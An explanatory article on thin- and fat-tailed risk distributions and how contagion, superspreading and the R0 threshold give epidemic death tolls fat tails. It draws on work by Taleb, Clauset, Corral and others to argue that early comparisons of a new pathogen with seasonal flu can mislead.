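# Fat-tailed and thin-tailed risk, and why comparing a new pathogen with seasonal flu can mislead

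## Thin-tailed and fat-tailed risks

Losses from a thin-tailed risk stay close to their average from year to year. A fat-tailed risk causes small losses in most years and, rarely, a loss larger than the losses of many ordinary years combined. The distinction comes from probability theory and matters to insurers, engineers and health officials because past losses predict future ones much better when the tail is thin.

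The losses so far are a rough guide to how large the total can become for some kinds of risk, but a badly misleading one for others. In early 2020, many people concluded that influenza was a greater worry than the new coronavirus, because the coronavirus had killed far fewer people than influenza kills in an ordinary winter. That follows only if the coronavirus's early death toll showed roughly how large the toll could become.

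### One case against the total

Adult height is the usual example of a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest and shortest adult men in the Guinness records, at 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. If the tallest man on record joined 1,000 men with an average height of 175 centimetres, the average would rise by about a millimetre. Wealth has a fat tail. If Bill Gates, with the $46 billion that Newman gives as his fortune in 2003, joined 1,000 people with $100,000 each, the average would rise to about $46 million, which is far from what anyone in the group has.

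Deaths from falls are thin-tailed, like heights. A fall kills one person, or at most a few, and does not make a neighbour's fall more likely. If 10,000 people in some country die of falls in an average year, and the deaths are independent, chance alone typically moves the annual total by about 100 either way (the square root of 10,000), or 1 percent. Icy winters and an ageing population will move it further, but it is hard to see how 20,000 people could die of falls in a single year.

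War deaths, like wealth, are concentrated in a few extreme cases. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard dataset of wars between states since 1823. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16,634,907. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 caused an average of 93,334 battle deaths each, or about 3.5 million in total, which is less than a quarter of the number in the Second World War.

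Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference with two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. An extreme total usually comes from several fairly extreme parts when the tail is thin, but from a single extreme part when it is fat.

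Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates a fat tail by imagining that Americans' heights still average about 1.7 metres but are distributed like war deaths. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (381 metres). Anyone measuring them in random order would record long runs of tiny people, then a single giant who would greatly raise the average.

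### Survival functions and the effect of doubling

A probability distribution describes how likely each range of values is. The most convenient form for studying risk is the survival function, S(x) = P(X ≥ x), which gives the probability that a quantity X is at least x. If S(1,000) = 0.02 for deaths in floods, one flood in fifty kills 1,000 people or more. The tail is the part of the distribution that covers the largest and rarest values, and thin-tailed and fat-tailed risks differ in how fast S(x) falls there.

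Four distributions serve as reference points:

- The normal distribution is the bell curve, and heights follow it closely. Far above the mean its survival function falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.
- The exponential distribution has S(x) = e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. It describes, for instance, the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment.
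- The lognormal distribution is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. Quantities that result from multiplying many independent factors tend towards it.
- The Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe wealth, has S(x) = (k/x)^α for every x above a minimum k. It is the simplest power law. The number α is the tail exponent, the speed at which the tail falls, and a smaller α means a fatter tail.

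A distribution is thin-tailed if its survival function falls at least as fast as an exponential, as those of the normal and the exponential do. It is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, as those of the lognormal and the Pareto do. Fat-tailed distributions are the heavy-tailed ones whose survival function falls roughly as a power law, x^(−α), which includes the Pareto but not the lognormal.

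Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, define "roughly" precisely by writing the condition as S(x) = L(x)·x^(−α), where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed positive t. A fat-tailed distribution can therefore differ from a pure power law for small and medium-sized events, as long as L meets this condition for very large ones.

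The easiest way to see the difference between the classes is to double the size of an event and calculate how many times rarer it becomes. In the table, Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x.

| Distribution and unit of size | S(x) | Size 1 to 2 | Size 2 to 4 | Size 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 1 − Φ(x) | 7 times rarer | 718 times | 51 billion times |
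| Exponential, in multiples of the mean | e^(−x) | 2.7 times | 7.4 times | 55 times |
| Lognormal with σ = 1, in multiples of the median | 1 − Φ(ln x) | 2.0 times | 2.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Pareto with α = 2, in multiples of the minimum | x^(−2) | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Pareto with α = 1, in multiples of the minimum | x^(−1) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The Pareto rows are constant because x cancels when (k/2x)^α is divided by (k/x)^α, leaving 2^(−α). In Taleb's invented figures for wealth, 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, so α = 2. Newman shows that only power laws have this property, which is why they are also called "scale-free".

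Under a normal distribution, each doubling of x reduces the probability of exceeding it by a larger factor than the previous doubling did. Taleb gives the probability of exceeding three standard deviations as 0.00135 and of exceeding six as about one in a billion. Two independent three-deviation events have a joint probability of about 1.8 in a million, so the pair is about 1,800 times as likely as a single six-deviation event. The lognormal lies in between. Each doubling of x adds the same amount to its logarithm, so the figures in the lognormal's row keep rising, but slowly.

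In the first column of figures, the exponential falls less from size 1 to size 2 than the Pareto with α = 2, even though the exponential has the thin tail. Ordinary events can look much the same under thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions, which differ clearly only among large events, where data are scarce.

Newman's estimate for the net worth of the richest Americans, those with more than $600 million in 2003, corresponds to an α of about 1.09, so slightly fewer than half of the people with at least a given fortune above that threshold have at least twice as much. Clauset's estimate for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths corresponds to an α of about 0.53, so about 69 percent of the wars that reach a given size above that threshold also reach twice that size.

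### "Fat", "heavy" and "long"

Other writers use these words differently. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, say that five people from different fields would probably give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, treat "fat-tailed" and "heavy-tailed" as synonyms and list three main mathematical definitions. Taleb calls tails "thick" if they have more weight in the extremes than the normal distribution, keeps "fat" for the most extreme of these, including power laws, and avoids "heavy" and "long".

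The mathematician Álvaro Corral follows the strict usage in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). Every fat-tailed distribution is subexponential, every subexponential one is long-tailed, and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed, but none of these implications holds in reverse. "Long-tailed" means that adding a fixed amount to a very large x hardly changes S(x). "Subexponential" means that the sum of two independent losses exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one loss does, because a single huge loss is nearly always responsible. The lognormal is subexponential but not fat-tailed, and *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) classifies it the same way.

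Readers also need to check which exponent a paper reports. Newman and Clauset report the exponent of the probability density (the curve whose area gives probabilities), which is α + 1. Some papers instead report ξ = 1/α, for which a larger number means a fatter tail. A reader who misses the convention can think a distribution has a finite mean when it doesn't.

The distinction between "heavy" and "fat" tails matters in practice because a lognormal always has a finite mean and a power law may not. For any quantity that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the survival function. That area can be divided into slices from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, each twice as wide as the one before. Under a power law with α = 2, the height of the function falls to a quarter at each step, so every slice has half the area of the previous one and the total is finite. With α = 1, the height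 only halves, so every slice has the same area and the total grows without limit. With α below 1, the slices get bigger. An uncapped power law therefore has no finite mean when α is 1 or less. The height of a lognormal falls by a larger factor at each step, so its slices eventually start to shrink.

A lognormal can resemble a power law until far into the tail. With σ = 3 instead of 1, the lognormal figures in the table would be 1.22, 1.27 and 1.32, while a power law with α = 1/3 gives 1.26 at every step. A few dozen events would not be enough to distinguish the two. Taleb therefore warns against treating a lognormal fit as reassuring, because the distribution behaves like a thin-tailed one at low variance and a very thick-tailed one at high variance.

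### What an average can tell

When a risk has a thin tail, the average of past years gives a planner most of the information they need. That average stabilizes quickly as data accumulate, and the next year will probably be close to it. The extremes are also modest. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* points out that even among a million values from a normal distribution, it is unlikely that any lies more than five standard deviations above the mean.

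Even in a lognormal distribution, a large spread makes the mean a less useful description of typical values. Taleb and colleagues plot an example in which 85 percent of values fall below the mean and half fall below 13 percent of it. The mean exists and is correct, but someone who observes only a handful of years will usually see no value close to it.

With a power law, the average may also take impossibly long to settle. Taleb calculates how many observations are needed to make an average as stable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution. For one-sided distributions, the number is 737 at α = 1.5, about 1.9 million at α = 1.25, and more than 100 trillion at α = 1.125. All three distributions have a finite mean, and in theory the average converges to it, but no historical record is long enough to steady the average at α = 1.125.

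When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a growing record never settles on a fixed value. Newman explains that any actual record still has an average, because it contains a finite number of finite values, but that average can differ enormously from one record to another. Cooke and colleagues suggest using a computer to draw random numbers between 0 and 1, divide 1 by each, and keep a running average of the results, which follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1. When they did this, the running average tended to climb, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a trend.

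Real losses have a ceiling, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but if α is below 1, most of the mean comes from events near the ceiling, which the historical record may not contain.

Rare, large losses can make up most of a risk's expected cost, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If each year brings a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million and a 99 percent chance of losing $100, the expected annual cost is $10,099, of which $10,000 comes from the rare case. Most ten-year records of that risk would contain only losses of $100, and so would understate its expected cost. Discarding the rare loss after it happens has the same effect. Cooke and colleagues report that the actuaries of the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the results of 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, a weight of 1 percent in their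 historical average, so that one year would not overwhelm the earlier experience. If flood losses are fat-tailed, that year provided much of the available information about what floods cost.

The worst case on record is a poor substitute for the average. Cooke and colleagues calculate the chance that the largest value in a sample is at least twice the second largest. That chance is 0.2 percent for 100 values from a normal distribution, but one half for a sample of any size from a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, was the costliest US hurricane until Katrina cost $91 billion in 2005.

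Long quiet stretches are also weak evidence that a risk has fallen or has a thin tail. Clauset counted only five large interstate wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) from 1940 to 2003, against 19 from 1823 to 1939. He then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as the one after 1940. Taleb notes that a fat-tailed risk can look thin-tailed until a large event arrives, so no run of calm years can prove that a tail is thin. A thin-tailed risk can hardly look fat-tailed, so one extreme event can be enough to rule out a thin tail.

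Rare events are often better described by their recurrence time, the average number of years between events of at least a given size. Clauset's model implies a recurrence time of about 161 years for a war as deadly as the Second World War. The actual gaps can be shorter or longer, and the same model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one such war in any given century.

### Counting the harm of a disease

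A novel pathogen is a disease agent new to humans or a strain to which most people have no immunity. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, one such pathogen arrives with a reproduction number, R0, of 2. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, so the first case leads to about two more, then four, then eight. People begin to avoid each other, and the outbreak ends after 3,000 infections. The attack rate, the share of a population infected over an epidemic or a season, is 30 percent.

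The disease kills 15 of the 3,000 people it infects, so its infection fatality rate (IFR), which is deaths divided by all infections, detected or not, is 0.5 percent. But the town's laboratory confirms only 500 cases, including all 15 deaths, so the case fatality rate (CFR), which is deaths divided by confirmed cases, is 3 percent. Because the two rates differ by a factor of six for the same outbreak, comparing one disease's CFR with another's IFR reflects differences in testing as much as differences between the diseases.

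The town would normally have 40 deaths from all causes over those months, but its registrar records 58. The 18 deaths above the expected number are called excess deaths. This count does not depend on testing, but it cannot show whether the three deaths beyond the 15 were undiagnosed infections or something else, such as heart attacks in people who stayed away from a crowded hospital.

All these figures are available only afterwards. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know the probabilities of the outcomes or cannot agree on them. A health ministry faces it when it hears of a novel pathogen before anyone has measured its IFR. The ministry cannot work out the odds the way a casino can by counting the pockets on a roulette wheel.

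## Why contagion produces outcomes of very different sizes

### Additive and multiplicative risks

If each of a country's 10 million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a fall from a ladder this year, about 100 people will die that way. These deaths are independent, so the total follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of about 10. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) lists the binomial among the thin-tailed distributions.

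Suppose the same country also faces a contagious disease. In 99 years out of 100, the disease fails to spread and kills nobody. In the remaining year, it kills 10,000 people, or one in every 1,000. Each person's annual risk is again 1 in 100,000, and the long-run average is still 100 deaths a year. But no year has close to 100 deaths, and the standard deviation is almost 1,000.

The two risks differ only in how much one person's death depends on another's. In the disease example, the correlation between any two people's deaths is about 0.001, which is too weak to notice by studying pairs of people. But 10 million people form about 50 trillion pairs, and together those correlations multiply the standard deviation of the total number of deaths by a hundred.

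Taleb and colleagues call risks like falls additive and risks like infection multiplicative. An infected person puts the people nearby at risk, and they can infect others. The risk to a population therefore does not simply scale up from the risk to one person, and it can be extreme even when the individual risk is low.

Taleb and colleagues drew this distinction in a reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues, who had compared COVID-19 with driving. Ioannidis's group estimated that, for people under 65 in 17 of 24 hard-hit places, the average daily risk of dying from the virus equalled that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Taleb's group rejects the estimate, but their main objection would stand even if it were right. If 1,000 more people than usual have died, the virus is almost certainly the cause, because car accidents do not come in surges of that size. The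 comparison may still help a 40-year-old decide whether to go to the shops, but it is much less useful to a health ministry, which needs to know how many people could die at once.

### How small differences in growth become large ones

An outbreak that grows at a steady daily rate r turns one case into e^(rt) cases after t days. Over 30 days, one case becomes about 20 at a rate of 0.1, 403 at a rate of 0.2 and 8,103 at a rate of 0.3. If the three rates are equally likely, the average outcome is about 2,842 cases, seven times what the average rate of 0.2 would produce.

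The average is so high because underestimating the growth rate produces a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. If a forecaster estimates a rate of 0.2, a true rate 0.1 higher leads to 7,700 more cases than expected, while one 0.1 lower leads to only 383 fewer. After 10 days, the average outcome is 1.36 times the outcome at the average rate, and after 60 days it is 135 times as large. Taleb and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a disease's growth rate raises the expected number of deaths, even when the true rate is as likely to be above the estimate as below it.

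Under one assumption about r, the outcome follows an exact power law. Suppose r has an exponential distribution with parameter λ, so that the probability of a rate of at least r is e^(−λr) and the average rate is 1/λ. The number of cases, X = e^(rt), reaches x only if r is at least (ln x)/t. Therefore

P(X ≥ x) = P(r ≥ (ln x)/t) = e^(−λ(ln x)/t) = x^(−λ/t).

If the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, the number of cases after t days, e^(rt), follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of λ/t. A thin-tailed growth rate therefore produces a fat-tailed number of cases, and the tail gets fatter every day. With an average growth rate of 0.2 per day, λ is 5, so α falls to 1 after five days and to about 0.17 after 30. When Taleb and colleagues drew a million values of r from an exponential distribution and calculated e^r for each, a single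 enormous value dominated the results.

The exact power law depends on r being exponentially distributed. This assumption is questionable because it gives some probability to growth rates that no pathogen could reach. If r follows a normal distribution instead, the number of cases follows a lognormal distribution rather than a power law. With the same mean and spread as the three rates above, the average after 30 days is still about 8,100 cases, or 20 times the outcome at the average rate. If r has a firm upper limit, so does the number of cases on any given day. Under all three assumptions, exponential growth turns modest differences in r into huge differences in the number of cases.

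### The threshold at R0 = 1

Whether an outbreak can keep growing depends on the reproduction number, R0. If R0 is below 1, each case leads to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak averages 1/(1 − R0) cases in total, or 10 when R0 is 0.9. If R0 is above 1, an outbreak can continue until infectious people mostly meet people who are already immune.

The final-size equation gives the share of the population, z, that such an epidemic infects before it ends:

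z = 1 − e^(−R0 z).

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation. In a population of N, the epidemic infects zN people, each of whom exposes R0 others on average, so the average person is exposed R0 z times. If exposures are distributed at random, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, and the probability of never being exposed is e^(−R0 z). The people who escape infection are those who are never exposed, so this probability must equal 1 − z.

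Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess z = 1, calculate the right-hand side, put the answer back in and repeat. With R0 = 2.5 the successive values are 0.918, 0.899 and 0.894, and they settle at 0.893, so the epidemic infects 89 percent of the population. With R0 = 1.3 it infects 42 percent, and with R0 = 1.1 it infects 18 percent.

Outbreak size changes most at the threshold, an R0 of 1. In a country of 10 million, an epidemic with an R0 of 1.1 would infect about 1.8 million people if it took off. With an R0 of 0.9, each imported case would lead to an outbreak of about 10 cases. The two values could easily be indistinguishable in the first weeks of data.

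Textbooks usually derive the equation from a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, but *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* points out that the probabilistic derivation applies far more generally. In the version in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* (2026), the hospital and intensive care admission rates drop out of the equation, so a mild disease and a deadly one with the same R0 would infect the same share of people.

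The equation assumes that people mix at random and never change their behaviour. For the hypothetical town in the previous section, where R0 was 2, it gives an attack rate of about 80 percent, but the outbreak there stopped at 30 percent because people became cautious.

### Superspreading and the luck of the first cases

An outbreak can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1. The first infected person may recover without infecting anyone, or infect two people who infect nobody else. To calculate how often this happens, epidemiologists use a branching process, a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new ones. Let q be the probability that the chain from a single case eventually dies out. If that case infects n people, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability q^n. So q equals the average of q^n over the possible values of n, weighted by their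 probabilities.

When everyone is equally infectious, n follows a Poisson distribution and the condition becomes q = e^(−R0(1 − q)). This is the final-size equation with q in place of 1 − z. With R0 = 2.5, about 11 percent of introductions die out.

Real infectiousness is much less even. Some people shed more virus than others, and some happen to be at a crowded indoor event on their most infectious day. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) modeled this unevenness by replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial. The negative binomial has the same mean, R0, but a variance of R0(1 + R0/k), where k is the dispersion parameter. With a smaller k, fewer people cause more of the infections. Faddy and Pettitt (2022) report in *Comparisons of statistical distributions for cluster sizes in a developing pandemic*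 that Lloyd-Smith's group estimated a k of 0.16 from the SARS outbreak in Singapore, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.64.

Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, fitted the same kind of model to the numbers of imported and local COVID-19 cases in different countries. Assuming an R0 of 2.5, they estimated k at about 0.1, which implies that roughly 10 percent of cases caused 80 percent of the transmission.

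If the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and dispersion parameter k, the probability q that an outbreak started by one case dies out solves q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k). The table gives q for an R0 of 2.5.

| Infectiousness | Cases that infect nobody | Introductions that die out | Chance that at least one of ten introductions takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
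| Equal for everyone (Poisson) | 8% | 11% | almost 100% |
| Moderately uneven (k = 1) | 29% | 40% | 99.99% |
| Very uneven (k = 0.16) | 64% | 79% | 90% |
| Very uneven (k = 0.1) | 72% | 86% | 78% |

With k = 0.1, six in seven introductions die out even though the average case infects 2.5 people. A country that has imported several cases without an epidemic may therefore have been lucky. If cases keep arriving, the chance that at least one starts an epidemic rises, reaching 95 percent after 20 introductions.

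The exact figures depend on k, which is hard to estimate. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* (2023) cites a systematic review in which estimates of k for COVID-19 ranged from 0.01 to 0.72, and the share of people responsible for 80 percent of infections ranged from 1 to 38 percent. At k = 0.72, the highest estimate, about 47 percent of introductions would die out. Still, 21 of the 26 studies in the review found significantly more variation than would be expected under a Poisson distribution.

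Superspreading also makes the surviving outbreaks larger at first. Falcó and Corral (2021), in *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events*, show that the average number of infected people at a given time depends on R0 but not on how unevenly people spread the disease. This average counts extinct outbreaks as zeros, so if more outbreaks go extinct, the others must be larger to keep the average the same. With R0 = 2.5 and k = 0.1, only 14 percent survive, compared with 89 percent when everyone is equally infectious, so the survivors average about 6.4 times as many cases at the same date. Health officials mostly see these survivors, since few people hear about the introductions that died out.

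Despite that early lead, an epidemic that takes off infects the same share of a well-mixed population whatever the value of k, because the final-size equation uses only the average number of infections per case. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (2023) distinguishes people who spread a disease because they have many contacts from people who are biologically more infectious. People with many contacts also tend to catch the disease early, after which growth slows, as in the recent mpox outbreak. Superspreading of this kind can therefore lower the total share infected. People who are only more infectious are no more likely than anyone else to catch the disease early, and can keep driving transmission throughout the epidemic.

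Kremer, Torneri and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, note that large outbreaks can occur even when R0 is less than 1. Uneven infectiousness makes outbreak sizes more variable. At R0 = 0.9, the average outbreak has 10 cases whatever the value of k, but the standard deviation is about 30 when everyone is equally infectious and about 95 when infectiousness is very uneven (k = 0.1). Falcó and Corral warn, however, that a large outbreak is not evidence of superspreading, because the Poisson model, which assumes equal infectiousness, also produces large outbreaks.

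### Is superspreading itself fat-tailed?

The negative binomial has an exponential tail, so it is thin-tailed however small k is. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, tested whether a thin tail was realistic. They searched the scientific literature for events in which one person had directly infected more than six others, and found 60. Of these, 45 involved SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, and 15 involved SARS-CoV, which causes SARS. The events averaged 19.7 secondary cases, and the largest, in a Hong Kong apartment, had 187.

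The tail fell too slowly for a negative binomial and was consistent with a power law with α between 1 and 2. To allow for errors in the data, Wong and Collins re-estimated α on 20,000 altered copies of the data. They multiplied each count by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the copies, and deleted up to ten events at random from each of the others. The estimated α stayed below 2 in every copy. An α between 1 and 2 would mean that the number of people one case infects has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

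These checks cannot correct for combining two different viruses. In *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions*, Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023) noticed that the two largest events in the data were both SARS. When they separated the viruses, a statistical test indicated that the two sets came from different distributions (p = 0.015). They also used a method designed for whole numbers, since standard estimators become erratic when many counts are equal. For SARS-CoV-2 alone, they estimated ξ at about 0.25, or an α of about 4. SARS still appeared to have infinite variance, though that estimate is shaky because it is based on only 15 events.

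Much larger datasets gave similar answers for COVID-19. Among 88,527 cases that health authorities traced in two Indian states in 2020, 71 percent had no known secondary cases and one had 39. From these data, Daouia and colleagues estimated an α of about 4.2. In South Korean data from the summer of 2021, when the Delta variant was dominant, α was about 4.8. South Korean data from early 2020 were less clear and could also fit an exponential tail. The Indian tracers found an average of only about 0.5 infections per case, too few to sustain an epidemic, so they must have missed many infections, perhaps including some large events.

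With an α of 1.67, which corresponds to the ξ of about 0.6 in the combined data, an event twice as large is about a third as common, while with an α of 4.2 it is about one-eighteenth as common. The later analysis is more convincing for COVID-19 because it treats the viruses separately and uses far more cases. It supports a fat tail, but one thin enough for the variance to be finite.

Even when the variance is finite, early estimates of R0 can easily be too low. *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 26 January 2020) warned that superspreading biases them downwards. Suppose that R0 is 2.5 and k is 0.1, and that investigators trace ten cases perfectly. Over many such investigations, the average estimate would be correct, but the median would be 1.7 and 62 percent of estimates would be below 2.5, because most samples this small miss the rare people who infect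 dozens.

Cluster sizes have fatter tails than the number of infections caused by one person, as one would expect if each generation of infections multiplies the differences in the last. Daouia and colleagues examined clusters in 11 countries and four US states, counting everyone infected in a local outbreak until it ended. The sizes appeared fat-tailed in 13 of the 15 places. The largest sample, 4,769 clusters in Colorado, had an α of about 1.9, and its largest cluster was 1,761 cases in a prison. The estimates for individual countries are much less reliable because several use fewer than 50 clusters, some of them collected from media reports.

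Cluster size also depends on the setting. Faddy and Pettitt compared COVID-19 clusters in ten settings and found that a Poisson distribution described household clusters adequately, while a negative binomial was adequate for six other settings, including schools and religious gatherings. In workplaces, restaurants and large shared accommodation such as dormitories, even the negative binomial understated the chance of a very large cluster. A dormitory can hold hundreds of people, so an outbreak there can grow much larger than one in a household, which soon runs out of people to infect.

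### A power law at the threshold

A chain of infections can produce a fat tail even if everyone is equally infectious. Corral explains that in a simple branching process with a fixed infection fatality rate, outbreak sizes have an exponential tail when R0 is below 1. When R0 is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. The sizes follow a power law, with α = 1/2, only when R0 is exactly 1. Corral's reanalysis of historical epidemics found that a lognormal fits them about as well as a power law.

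The exponent comes from a well-known result about fair games. Suppose we go through the cases one at a time, counting the infected people we have not yet reached. Each step removes one person from the count and adds the people whom that person infected. At R0 = 1, each person infects one other on average, so the count tends neither to rise nor to fall, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The outbreak ends when the count reaches zero. The chance that a gambler who starts with one coin is still playing after n rounds falls roughly as 1/√n. Each round corresponds to one infection, so the chance that an outbreak reaches n infections also falls roughly as 1/√n.

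When R0 is at the threshold of 1 and everyone infected is equally infectious, about 8 percent of outbreaks reach 100 infections, 0.8 percent reach 10,000 and 0.08 percent reach a million. About 1 outbreak in 40 reaches 1,000 infections at this threshold, but only about 1 in 100,000 does when R0 is 0.9.

Many pathogens are unlikely to have an R0 of exactly 1 by chance, but Corral suggests that society's response may push their reproduction numbers towards 1. An epidemic with a higher R0 grows until people take measures that reduce the reproduction number, ideally to slightly below 1. The number of deaths then controls the strength of the response, which in turn controls the number of deaths. Physicists call systems that move to a threshold by themselves self-organized critical.

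A simulation in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) offers some support for this idea. It modelled 10 million people, each with their own willingness to take risks, and included no government intervention. A person's willingness fell as infections rose and recovered each time they were exposed without catching the disease. When people regained their confidence quickly, the epidemic came in a series of shrinking waves, nine in one run and at least 14 in another, and the average reproduction number approached 1. When people ignored the danger, there was a single large wave and the reproduction number did not tend towards 1. Manrubia and Zanette point out that reproduction numbers around the world also stayed near 1 after the first waves of COVID-19.

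An epidemic that reaches the threshold late can still become very large. In the simple branching process, half of all outbreaks go on to exceed about 22,000 infections if R settles at 1 when 100 people are infectious, and about 2.2 million if it settles there when 1,000 are.

Corral calls the argument highly idealized. The result depends on which values of R0 occur in nature and on how R changes under control measures. A government that pushed R down to 0.5 and kept it there would end the outbreak quickly. If superspreading followed a power law with an infinite variance, α would be greater than 1/2, so the tail would be somewhat thinner. The infection fatality rate can also rise when an epidemic overwhelms hospitals. Taleb and colleagues cite Lombardy and New York City in the spring of 2020 as places where the pressure on services displaced other patients.

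There is also reason to expect something closer to a lognormal distribution, which usually results from multiplying many varying factors. The death toll of an epidemic is the number of people within its reach multiplied by the attack rate and the infection fatality rate, and each of these is itself the product of other factors. A power law is therefore plausible in theory, but a lognormal is not ruled out, and Corral adds that a plausible theory does not strengthen the historical evidence.

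### What limits the tail

An epidemic's size is limited by how many people it can reach. If a disease with an R0 of 2.5 and an infection fatality rate of 0.5 percent spread through a world of 8 billion people without any response, the final-size equation implies about 36 million deaths. For most of history, oceans and slow travel set a much lower limit. Norman and colleagues argue that modern transport has fattened the tail, so past epidemics understate how far a new one could spread. Their note does not measure this effect, and Corral points to an opposing change, since containment measures should work better now than they did in the Middle Ages.

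Immunity slows an epidemic long before everyone has had the disease. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects R0(1 − v) others on average. This number falls below 1 once v exceeds the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, which is 60 percent for an R0 of 2.5. Many people are still infectious when an uncontrolled epidemic reaches the threshold, so it continues until 89 percent of the population has been infected. If 60 percent are immune before the disease arrives, a large epidemic can't start. Novel pathogens are dangerous partly because almost no one is immune at first.

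People also protect themselves without being ordered to. Manrubia and Zanette cite the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which ended with far fewer cases than models had predicted. Those models included official control measures but left out spontaneous changes in people's habits. Taleb and colleagues note that restaurants in Sweden lost many of their customers in the spring of 2020, even though the government did not impose a lockdown. Such caution fades as infections fall, so it may limit the height of a wave without preventing the next one.

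The multiplication that makes epidemics dangerous also increases the effect of interventions. At a reproduction number of 2.5, one case leads to about 9,500 cases in the tenth generation. If masks or better ventilation prevent one transmission in five, the reproduction number falls to 2 and the tenth generation has about 1,000 cases, a reduction of 89 percent. Taleb and colleagues recommend reducing superspreading events, quarantining travellers from distant places and adopting cheap measures such as face masks.

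Uneven transmission can make targeted measures especially effective. Wong and Collins simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people with an average of ten contacts each. The number of contacts had a fat tail in one version and an exponential tail in the other. In the fat-tailed network, isolating everyone with more than ten contacts, about a fifth of the population, brought the reproduction number below 1. In the exponential network, the same rule isolated about half the population and still didn't stop the epidemic. Wong and Collins assumed that officials know who has the most contacts. In practice officials rarely do, but they can often identify the gatherings where one person could infect dozens.

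## What the historical record of epidemics shows

Theory does not settle whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law or a lognormal, so researchers have turned to historical death counts. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) assembled 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, beginning with the Plague of Athens in 429 BC. The latest entries include COVID-19, which had killed about 133,500 people when they compiled the list in April 2020. Corral notes that most of the figures come from Wikipedia's list of epidemics.

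The median epidemic on the list killed 76,000 people, while the average death toll is 4.9 million. The Black Death (137.5 million deaths), the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (62.5 million) and the influenza pandemic of 1918 (58.5 million) account for 74 percent of the deaths.

### The case for a fat tail

Cirillo and Taleb begin with a maximum-to-sum plot, which shows, after each epidemic in date order, the largest death toll so far divided by the total so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio must eventually approach zero, because the total outgrows any single event. For 72 values from an exponential distribution, it would typically end at about 7 percent. For the epidemics, it was 88 percent after the Plague of Justinian, 65 percent after the Black Death, and still 39 percent in 2020. Cirillo and Taleb take this as a sign that even the mean may be infinite.

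Cirillo and Taleb then measured the tail with the Hill estimator. For each event above a chosen threshold, the death toll is divided by the threshold, and the average natural logarithm of these ratios is an estimate of ξ, or 1/α. For example, four epidemics on the list killed more people than the third plague pandemic, which began in 1855 and killed 18.5 million. With 18.5 million as the threshold, the logarithms average 1.21, so α is 0.82. If the threshold drops to 10 million, the third plague pandemic is included too and α falls to 0.63. Because the choice of threshold matters so much, statisticians plot the estimate for many thresholds and look for a range where it is stable. Cirillo and Taleb concluded from their plot that ξ was above 1, which puts α below 1.

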